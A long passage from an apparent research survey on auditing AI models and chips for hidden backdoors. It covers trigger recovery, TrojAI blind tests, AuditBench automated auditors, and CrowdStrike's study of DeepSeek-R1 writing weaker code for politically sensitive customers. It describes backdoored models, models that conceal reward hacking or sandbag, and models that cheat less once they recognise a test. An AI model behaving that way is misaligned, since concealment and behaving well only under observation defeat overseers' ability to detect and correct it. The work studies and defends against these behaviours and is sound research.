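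The backdoor against a named person is harder to find because it has no trigger text. The model produces negative statements about the person when the conversation turns to them, and the strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. A search through tokens would miss this unless the auditor already suspected who the target was.

### Finding a trigger without running the model

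Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead looks for the trigger in the weights alone, by comparing a suspect model with the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from. Each token in the vocabulary gets a score for how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. On its own, this score is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned versions of the base model, and looks for tokens that stand out in the suspect model.

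For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models with about 360 million parameters each, the method's highest-ranked candidate was a token from the trigger. For example, when a trigger began with "Quartz ledger", the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The auditor can then try likely phrases containing that word, which takes only queries.

A recovered word is also useful for defence. Across six backdoored models, deleting the word from incoming prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without making ordinary answers less accurate. This was slightly more effective than editing the weights to remove the backdoor.

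Recovering the trigger may be harder in larger models, and Khilar did not test the final method on any model above 500 million parameters. All the backdoors concerned one artificial task, in which the trigger makes the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method also failed against two kinds of adaptive attacker that Khilar devised, one of which suppressed the signal without weakening the backdoor.

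## Blind tests of auditors with and without the weights

Researchers have mostly tested backdoor detectors on models they built or chose themselves, so they can easily fit a detector to their own backdoors without meaning to. BAIT and ICLScan both did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on new models. In a blind test, someone else chooses the models and keeps the answers secret until the detector's results are in. IARPA's TrojAI programme ran such tests for detectors that had access to the weights. Smaller experiments have compared auditors with different kinds of access.

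### TrojAI's withheld models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran TrojAI's tests in rounds. For each round, evaluators trained clean and backdoored models, published some for the research teams to practise on, and withheld the rest. They built 19,264 models in total, about half of them backdoored. The tasks ranged from image classification to cybersecurity, and the largest models were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

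The teams never received the withheld models. Each team packaged its detector as software and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme wanted automatic tools, and that teams with access to the test models could have solved the problem by hand. The arrangement also stopped anyone from spotting a backdoor by reading a model's inputs and outputs, as an auditor with query-only access would. TrojAI treated that kind of audit as out of scope.

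The tests were not perfectly blind, because a team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score each time. The team could gradually fit its detector to models it had never seen. NIST kept a second hidden set in many rounds to check for this, but not in the language-model rounds.

The programme also changed how it scored the detectors. At first it used cross-entropy, which penalises a detector by

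$$-\bigl[y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

where $q$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that the model is backdoored, and $y$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A detector that gives a clean model a probability of 0.9 loses 2.3 points, and one that gives it 0.999 loses 6.9. Teams learned to avoid the heaviest penalties by capping their probabilities, and they spent a lot of time on calibration. TrojAI then switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. That is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it is less useful to a customer with a single suspect model, who has nothing to rank it against and needs to know what score should cause alarm.

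Later rounds published fewer practice models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored, because a real auditor would seldom have hundreds of labelled examples. Most teams adapted. But Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the features of a particular round, and that their scores were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in the weights did worse as models grew. Those that tried to reconstruct the trigger held up better but needed much more computing power. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

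### Backdoors that work less often

The test set for TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024 contained only 12 models. Four teams submitted detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. These scores are unlikely to be luck, because if half of the models were backdoored, a detector that guessed at random would rank every backdoored model above the clean ones about once in 924 attempts.

The round was fairly easy, though. To qualify, a backdoored model had to produce the payload more than 95% of the time for each of its triggers. The triggers and payloads were also fixed phrases, which the models had almost memorized. One model, for instance, always continued the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The evaluators decided this made the backdoors too easy to find, and in a later round they used payloads that varied with the question, such as a correct answer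 that turned into an advertisement for a fictional product.

Reese and colleagues then ran each team's best detector on 12 other models from the same round, which had been left out of the official set because none of their triggers reached 95%. The scores of the four detectors that had been perfect varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing. The exact scores are uncertain with so few models, since a single backdoored model that ranks below all the clean ones lowers the ROC-AUC by a twelfth. But a drop from 1.0 to about 0.5 is far too large for one or two models to explain.

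A similar experiment on an earlier round gave a much milder result. The models in that round answered questions about a passage of text, and the evaluators used an F1 score from 0 to 1 to measure how closely the answers matched the attacker's target. The official backdoors all scored above 0.75, while the weaker ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and none exceeded 0.6. When Reese and colleagues ran every team's submissions on the weaker backdoors, the median loss of ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

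It isn't clear why the two rounds differed. The question-answering teams had 120 practice models, compared with 12 in the language-model round, so they may have learned more general signs of tampering. The language-model detectors may also have relied on the near-perfect memorisation that a trigger with a 95% success rate requires. BAIT has this weakness and missed both models that praised a politician only about half the time. Such backdoors still matter, because an attacker with many unwitting users can still succeed with one that often fails.

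### Probing a model's internal activity

TrojAI's evaluators also tried linear probes, which look for a sign of the backdoor in a model's internal activity. As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list at every layer. The evaluators recorded the list $h$ for the final token of many inputs, and calculated

$$w=\bar h_{\text{active}}-\bar h_{\text{inactive}}$$

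where $\bar h_{\text{active}}$ is the average over inputs that contained the trigger and produced the payload, and $\bar h_{\text{inactive}}$ is the average over all the others. The probe's score for a new input is the product $w\cdot h$, and a high score suggests that the backdoor is active.

A probe could do well on this test by recognising the last word of the trigger, so the evaluators repeated the experiment with that word at the end of the clean inputs too. Probes on the model's input layer then did no better than chance, but probes from about the fourth layer on did nearly as well as before. The model's internal activity evidently reflected the coming payload as well as the input text.

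The evaluators tested 40 models and trained a separate probe for each backdoor at each layer. At the best layer for each backdoor, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The gap between the two comes mostly from where the evaluators placed the payload in the training examples. The probes averaged 0.998 when it came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Attack success mattered much less once the evaluators accounted for placement. All of these figures are slightly inflated because the evaluators chose the best layer using the same data they used to score it.

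However, the probes don't solve the auditor's problem, because the evaluators needed the trigger to train them. Someone who knows the trigger can already test the model with it or block any message that contains it. The experiment shows that an active backdoor can leave a clear internal trace, but not that an auditor could find the trace without first finding the trigger.

### What an auditor without the weights can take from TrojAI

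An auditor with the weights can also send queries, so weight access can only add to what an auditor can do. A good score for a detector that reads the weights is therefore weak evidence of what queries alone could achieve. BAIT is a partial exception, since it came first in one of TrojAI's 12-model rounds without needing the weights.

The detectors' failures are no easier to apply to query-only auditors. Detectors that fell to chance on the weaker backdoors were relying on particular signs, and a different test might have found the same backdoors from the models' answers. The effect of a weaker backdoor on a query test is more predictable, since halving the attack success rate roughly doubles the number of random prompts an auditor needs. Finding the trigger is still the hard part, and TrojAI didn't test whether anyone could do that by querying a model.

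### Teams of people with different access

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, made a more direct comparison. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that grades its answers to get high marks, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of the four found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only send queries.

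The result favours wider access, but only one team was limited to queries, and a different team might have succeeded with the same access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which of the two made the difference. Data access alone may have been enough, because a team that can search the training text may find a description of the behaviour. The model also had no secret trigger, and its objective could affect any conversation, which should have made it easier to find by queries than a backdoor.

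*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gave auditors the different task of identifying sandbagging models, which deliberately do worse than they could on a test of their abilities. The auditors could not do this with query access alone, plausibly because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model can't solve the problem or is holding back.

Games like these are expensive, and a team cannot play the same one twice because it learns the answer at the end. Researchers have therefore started using language models as auditors.

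### Automated auditors

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test automated auditors on many models at once. It contains 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half were trained on example conversations showing the behaviour, and half on invented documents describing it. All of them then went through a weaker or stronger form of training not to admit to it.

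The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model and write the suspect model's system prompt, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

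| Extra tool | Access it needs | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | Chat | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | Control of the answer's opening | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's message | Control of the raw prompt | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | Control of the raw prompt | 58.0% |
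| Steering the model towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all used a varied set of prompts written by another language model. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat, and the auditor often didn't use them at all. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have asked the model to continue plain text, it never did.

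Petri, an automated auditor that Kai Fronsdal and colleagues released in 2025, turns each short instruction it is given into a long conversation with the suspect model and scores the transcripts for anything worrying or strange. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with 106 of its standard instructions and gave their own auditor the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. With these transcripts, the auditor's correct identifications rose from 17 to 41 in 64 investigations of models that wrongly defer to users, but fell from 60 to 37 for models that withhold information to protect animals. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which led the auditor to pursue those ideas and ask fewer questions of its own. The results are therefore stronger evidence about these instructions than about what Petri could find with better ones.

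AuditBench doesn't measure false accusations, because every model in it has something to find. An auditor with ten guesses can also be wrong nine times and still succeed. A regulator who received ten suspicions about a model would need some way to tell which, if any, was true.

### Constant behaviours and conditional ones

Some of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattering the user, promoting the model itself or trying to form an emotional bond, show up in almost any conversation. The automated auditor reliably found these three through ordinary chat. Others appear only under a certain condition, which makes them more like backdoors. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests it is generating training data for other models.

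With chat alone, the auditor rarely discovered the suspect model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, and none of the tools that used the weights helped. When the auditor could have the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then asked the model how it treated people from other companies.

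Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner starts in much the same way, by having a model write text the user would normally supply. AuditBench adds evidence that this can reveal a condition to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But the version with 14 successes learned its behaviour from conversations, half of which demonstrated it, so auditors might find less in a more lightly poisoned model.

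Another conditional behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appears when someone brings up specific legislation. In one version of a model with this behaviour, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone, in 8 with a tool that lists active features inside the model, and in 15 with the best query tools. This is weaker evidence than the Anthropic case because the test wasn't fully blind, as Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on that model and 11 others.

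A behaviour that appears only under certain conditions can still be easy to find. The model that protects animals also behaves normally most of the time, yet the auditor identified its behaviour in 60 of 64 investigations by chat alone, perhaps because harm to animals is an obvious subject to ask about. All 14 behaviours concern subjects or situations that an auditor could plausibly think of, and none depends on an arbitrary phrase like the triggers in *Sleeper Agents*. The success rates therefore probably overstate how often such an auditor would find a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary phrase.

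### Models that recognise an audit

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way for an auditor as for anyone else. That assumption has become less safe as models have become better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this figure and warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

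Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a correct description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a false one. All six models did worse on the safety tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better because they were being tested.

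Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

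Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The company did not estimate how the model would have behaved without that awareness. Its investigators also measured the influence of awareness by examining the model's internal activity. A query-only auditor would have to rely on what the model wrote, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

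None of these models is known to have a backdoor. But an attacker could exploit the same ability, because a trigger can be any condition the model can recognise, including that nobody is testing it. The 2024 date in *Sleeper Agents* was a crude version of this, since it stood for the time after release. If the model recognises every test, auditors learn nothing about the backdoor from clean results.

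An auditor could still catch a model that sometimes mistakes test prompts for real ones. If the model had an independent 4% chance of making this mistake on each prompt, and produced an obvious payload whenever it did, 74 prompts would give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing the payload. AISI's 96% figure can't be used directly in this calculation, because a model may consider whether it is in a test without deciding that it is, or notice the test without mentioning it. Test prompts also tend to share giveaways, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. This is a strong reason to build tests from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did.

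The problem casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. In AISI's tests of whether a model would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution in reading such results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Opus 4.7 may be the safer model, but a model that behaved well only under observation would also have a perfect record.

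### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries are not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors cannot try every input. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. They can also study the internal features that produce an answer, or fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns. Queries may show that a model fails, but they reveal much less about why it fails or what else might cause the same failure. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data and internal documents.

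The main objection to giving auditors a model's weights is security. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and each outsider who holds them adds to the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can use the weights without taking a copy. A developer could offer an interface that runs the auditor's methods on the developer's computers, or invite the auditor to a secure site. Contracts could impose the same confidentiality duties that bind auditors in other industries.

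TrojAI provides some practical evidence for this reply, although NIST was protecting its test answers rather than a commercial secret. The teams' detectors read the weights of thousands of models that the teams never held. But fixing a faulty submission was slow, and a researcher who saw an odd result couldn't investigate it by hand. That would be a serious handicap in an audit like that of Marks and colleagues, where people had to work out what to look for as they went.

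A developer could also give auditors more than plain chat access without handing over the weights. In AuditBench, letting the auditor control the raw prompt and use a second model to write varied inputs raised the success rate from 35.5% to as much as 58.0%. BAIT recovered payloads from closed OpenAI models using only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

AuditBench found that the best query tools beat every tool that used the weights. But it gave its automated auditor only one extra tool at a time, so it did not test whether the weights would help an auditor that already had the best query tools. The tools for reading a model's internal activity also produced long, noisy output that the auditor often misread. On models trained to hide a reward-hacking trick for coding tests, one tool pointed to features about the format of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general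 questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor, or a person, might have investigated those features.

Access to the weights doesn't guarantee detection either, as the proofs about random features and obfuscation show for some backdoors. Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor, even with the weights. They also note that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned training data, in which case even the developer's staff couldn't consult it. On the AuditBench models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

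## Observations of models and chips in use

TrojAI's evaluators could score detectors because they had planted the backdoors and recorded them. Nobody has such a record for a commercial model or chip, so an auditor who finds odd behavior in one has to work out whether it is real, what causes it and whether anyone intended it.

### Political words and vulnerable code

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike asked the model to write code and added irrelevant political details to the prompt. CrowdStrike ran the model outside DeepSeek's app and interface, so no filter on either could affect the results. It judged the model only by what it wrote, as an auditor with query-only access would.

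CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was an assistant that generates code, and most versions also identified the customer. The customer might be a hospital or an industrial control system, and might be "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. Each model attempted each task five times under each of 121 versions of the prompt, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the scoring model correctly identified which code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

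When the prompt had no added details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Mentioning Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

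Some programs were much worse than these averages. In one test, the model wrote a secure payment script when the prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote secret values directly into the code. That script also wasn't valid in its programming language, though the model's reply described it as following PayPal's best practices. In another test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. The site looked finished, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

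DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike used no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

### How strong the evidence is

The difference in refusals is far too large to be due to chance, but the figure for Tibet is less certain. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in 70. CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so one or two would probably show such a gap even if the added words had no effect.

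CrowdStrike reports that several effects were statistically significant but doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Combined figures would be more convincing. The total of 121 versions suggests that the researchers paired each place or group with 12 descriptions of the customer, which would give 3,000 answers for Tibet alone, but they don't report a combined rate. The judge's mistakes are less of a concern because, if they were equally common with and without the political words, they would make a real difference look smaller.

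CrowdStrike sells security products, and its article ends with an offer to try them, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the findings but does not test them. Anyone with enough computing power could test them, because the weights are public and CrowdStrike published most of the words it added.

CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Even an auditor who suspected the Tibet prompt would need about 410 answers with it and 410 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. If the effect depended on an arbitrary word, testing every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 20 million queries, and many harmless tokens would look suspicious by chance.

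### Triggers that nobody planted

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the results, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could then have learned to associate certain names with bad things, which could have affected its code as well as its political answers. CrowdStrike suggests this may be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behaviour has harmful effects on unrelated tasks.

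If this explanation is right, the vulnerable code is not a backdoor, because nobody planted it. It resembles the natural trojans of Reese and colleagues, which models learn from training data nobody has tampered with. The match is inexact, though, because DeepSeek may have chosen the political training on purpose without wanting or expecting its effect on code.

TrojAI's evaluators found clear examples of natural trojans in image classifiers. They tested whether the error rate of a clean classifier that could recognise military facilities depended on when and where the pictures were taken. The error rate changed sharply for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00, with a z-score of −14.3 (scores beyond about ±2 are usually considered significant). The classifier also made far fewer errors on pictures from a band of longitudes roughly from the eastern Mediterranean to Iran. The evaluators had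 picked the most extreme of 288 possible time windows, which exaggerates the time-of-day result, but not nearly enough to explain it.

The evidence for language models is much thinner. Reese and colleagues write that very few studies have looked for natural trojans in them. Their own chapter on the subject examines deliberately poisoned models and does not count natural trojans. In one experiment, they gave two backdoored Gemma 2 models and a clean one a few prompts containing the trigger words "thick" and "seriously". Each backdoored model attended more to its own trigger than the other models did. The experiment shows how a planted trigger affects a model's internal activity, but not how often a clean model acquires something similar by itself.

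Natural trojans could also cause false alarms, because there is no obvious way for a detector that searches for odd shortcuts to distinguish natural ones from those an attacker planted. Reese and colleagues propose testing whether detectors wrongly flag clean models more often when those models have stronger natural weaknesses, but they leave the experiment for future work. The share of TrojAI's false positives that had this cause is therefore still unknown.

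Results from TrojAI's purpose-built models cannot show how common backdoors are in released models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's models before release, but the results described earlier concern sabotage and awareness of being tested, not planted triggers. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a red team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also warn that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because the number of possible inputs is huge and triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

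### Why answers seldom reveal intent

An experiment like CrowdStrike's can show that certain words change the code a model writes, because everything else in the prompt stays the same. The cause is harder to establish, since very different training histories can lead to the same answers. DeepSeek could have paired the names with bad code on purpose, or the bad code could be a side effect of the model's political training. The training data could also have included public web pages where the names appeared next to poor code. If two of these histories would produce the same response to every prompt, further queries cannot distinguish them.

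Queries can help when the explanations predict different answers. A saboteur would presumably want code that runs and hides its flaws, so a payment script that isn't valid code doesn't fit that aim well. CrowdStrike's prompts also included groups run by the Islamic State, which developers in most countries would treat as dangerous. If the code for those groups was just as bad, the cause might be a general association with disapproved groups rather than anything specific to Chinese politics. CrowdStrike doesn't report how often the code for those groups was flawed.

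In some of the refusals, the model's written reasoning included the phrase "a sensitive group" for the Falun Gong and a discussion of whether helping might be against policies, which suggests that the model had learned a rule about them. But a model's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of its answer, and clever sabotage could look like carelessness. An auditor would need DeepSeek's training data and internal records to settle the question.

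### A locked function in a military-grade chip

Chip inspectors faced the same problem in a 2012 dispute over the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array. Customers configure the circuit of such a chip after buying it. Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, developed the ProASIC3 and promised that nobody could read a customer's configuration out of it. Customers used it in weapons, aircraft and nuclear power plants, where the configuration could be a valuable secret.

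In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) describe how they found a way to read an Actel chip without its circuit design or a golden chip. They used files produced by Actel's design software to learn some of the commands for the chip's test port, a standard connection that engineers use to check a chip. They then tried other possible commands and found many that did something undocumented, including one that required a 128-bit key.

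The key was too long to guess, so the researchers measured tiny changes in the chip's power consumption as it checked their guesses. They extracted the key in about a day and estimated that ordinary laboratory equipment would have needed 2,000 years. They had learned that the chip had a locked function by sending it commands, but they needed the power measurements to unlock it. The key let them change protected memory and, after more work on the chip's control registers, read the customer's configuration.

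Skorobogatov and Woods called this a "backdoor" and insisted that it was deliberate, citing traces of it in Actel's own design software. Microsemi replied that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", as Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) reports. In the exchange quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), Microsemi said the function was an internal test facility, which it disabled in every chip it shipped and which nobody could enter without the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that this protection depended on a special setting that the company didn't tell customers about, and that they could extract the passcode too.

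Errata Security (2012) suggested that the researchers and Microsemi might both be right. Customers may have shipped their products at a lower security level without knowing about a higher one, which would explain how the researchers got in and why Microsemi denied building a backdoor. But this didn't excuse the company's assurance that nobody could read the configuration, which the researchers had shown to be false.

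Some news reports blamed China, where the chip was supposedly manufactured. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the researchers never made that accusation. But their early summary made the mistake easy, because it described an American chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". A researcher quoted in Schneier on Security thought it highly improbable that a factory had added such a complex function to someone else's design. He noted that a factory could much more easily switch on a function that Actel had meant to leave off.

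Skorobogatov later reported that Microsemi had reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. On this evidence, it was an undocumented feature with a serious security flaw, not a hardware trojan. Actel had designed it deliberately, as the researchers said, but the traces in the software don't show that Actel wanted anyone to use it against customers. Skorobogatov and Woods say in their conference slides that an outsider analysing a chip as a black box cannot distinguish a trojan added at the foundry from a backdoor left by a contractor or a feature kept for testing.

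A more recent case shows that inputs and outputs alone can sometimes expose a hidden function. In 2024, Quarkslab's *mifare classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* described a secret key in contactless cards with a chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. The researchers fuzzed the chip, sending it many unusual inputs to see how it reacted, and found that it accepted an unknown key. They recovered the key and found that every card with that chip had the same one. Anyone who knows it can work out all the customer's own keys after a few minutes with a card. Hotels in the United States, Europe and India were using these cards, and many customers probably didn't know who made the chips.

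Quarkslab doesn't say who added the key or why. Fudan's older chips contained a similar function with a different key, which also worked on some old cards from the European manufacturers NXP and Infineon. That makes it harder to blame Fudan alone. The function might be a shared test feature, a copied design or something malicious, and the cards' responses don't show which.

### Why there are so few confirmed cases

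Neither of these cases is a confirmed hardware trojan. Paar (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans*, told a summer school that there were no true hardware trojans in the wild and that all the examples came from academia. By his count, researchers published 1,140 works in 2021 that mentioned hardware trojans or malicious hardware, up from 17 in 2007. Tech Design Forum, in *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures*, similarly knows of no publicly disclosed trojan that anyone used without the chip designer's knowledge. It describes the known cases as backdoors that designers had put in themselves and failed to protect.

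The most famous accusation, which remains unconfirmed, is Bloomberg's 2018 report that someone had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made by Supermicro. New Electronics' *Trust no-one* notes that government agencies on both sides of the Atlantic said they could find no evidence of this, and that it was unclear whether the extra component did what Bloomberg's sources claimed. Even if the story were true, the attacker would have added a separate chip to the board rather than altered the circuit inside an existing one.

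Hardware trojans may be rare, since an attacker needs access to a design or a factory and can't easily correct a mistake once the chips are in use. Attacking through software is usually easier.

But a trojan could also go unnoticed. In a study commissioned by Germany's information security agency, researchers hid extra chips under components on a laptop's main board, then tried to find them with the optical checks a buyer might carry out on delivery. idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024) reports that the chips were barely noticeable under a microscope or even on an X-ray. The study's leader, Peter Langendörfer, concluded that manipulation is possible at any stage of production and "incredibly difficult to find" afterwards. A change inside a chip would be even smaller than these added chips.

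Some discoveries may also stay secret. A company that finds a trojan in its products has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency may prefer to watch or exploit it. Paar points to strong indications that Crypto AG weakened one of its cipher machines during the Cold War, allegedly in cooperation with intelligence services. The case shows how long a deliberate weakness in trusted equipment can stay hidden from the public, although the machine was not a computer chip.

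The $3/n$ rule for clean tests also applies here. Suppose that each existing trojan has a chance $d$ of being found and made public, independently of the others. If there are $N$ trojans and no confirmed cases, then with 95% confidence

$$N\lesssim\frac{3}{d}$$

If one trojan in 100 is discovered, the empty record is consistent with up to 300 trojans, and if only one in 1,000 is discovered, with up to 3,000. Nobody has a good estimate of $d$, but the contactless cards are some reason to think it is low. Quarkslab's researchers found the hidden function in Fudan's chip with what they called "quick fuzzing", but the chip had been on the market for about four years before Quarkslab published the finding.

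## Where the comparison between chips and models holds and where it fails

Researchers were comparing backdoors with hardware trojans before chatbots were common. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) considered a company that buys a trained neural network as it might buy a ready-made circuit block. They wrote that a compromised product of either kind works correctly on almost all inputs and misbehaves only under a rare condition, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose it. Pan and Mishra, in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, add that both threats pair a rare trigger with a small payload, and that a rogue employee or an outside supplier could insert either.

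According to Pan and Mishra, one major difference is that a backdoor mainly makes a model predict the wrong thing, while a hardware trojan can also leak information or shut a device down. That was a fair description of image classifiers, but backdoors in language models can do more. The models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote vulnerable code, and a model with access to files and email could leak information too. Reese and colleagues admit that TrojAI began with simple misclassification and that its planners did not originally imagine backdoors that produce vulnerable code.

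The differences that Liu and colleagues named have held up better. A neural network only approximates the right answer and its users tolerate occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer alone is not a sign of tampering. The buyer also has no equivalent of a golden chip to compare the network with, and has to rely on testing. Liu and colleagues found one defence that needs no access to the weights. They passed each image through a second network that reproduces ordinary images well and distorts unusual ones. This stopped 90.2% of triggers from working and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 2%. But the ordinary images were handwritten digits and the triggers were printed digits, which are easy to tell apart. A similar filter for prompts would have much more trouble, because people often send chatbots unusual text.

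### The two cases feature by feature

The table compares a finished chip with a model that an auditor can only query.

| Feature | Finished chip | Model with query-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Readable design | The designer has one; a buyer of a sealed chip usually doesn't | None |
| Specification of correct output | Exact for most circuits | None for most prompts |
| Input space | $2^{64}$ patterns for 64 input wires | About $3\times10^{23}$ strings of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000 |
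| Memory between inputs | Counters and stored values can build up for as long as the chip runs | Usually only the current conversation |
| Random variation in outputs | Little or none in most circuits | Answers often differ from one run to the next |
| Identical copies | Chips vary physically, and an attacker may alter only some of them | Copies of a file match exactly, but the auditor can't see which file is running |
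| Cost per test | About a billionth of a second in the best case | Often seconds, and sometimes a fee |
| Destructive inspection | Possible on a sample of chips | No equivalent |
| Physical side channels | Power, heat, timing and emissions | No direct measurements of the hardware; some interfaces return token probabilities |

### What chip testers have and model auditors lack

The chip tester's biggest advantages are the design and the specification. The design lets the tester list the rare signals and work out which inputs activate several at once. The specification lets the tester flag any wrong output bit as suspicious, even without having anticipated the payload. An auditor who obtained a model's weights would still have neither advantage. The weights are numbers from which the auditor can't simply read the conditions a model responds to, and no specification defines the correct answer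 to an open-ended request, such as one for a poem.

Speed matters less than it seems from the table. MERO's test sets averaged 14,534 patterns, which a tester could apply in about 15 microseconds at a billion patterns a second. An auditor sending 1,000 queries a second could send that many prompts in 15 seconds, but has nothing comparable to the circuit design to show which 14,534 prompts to send.

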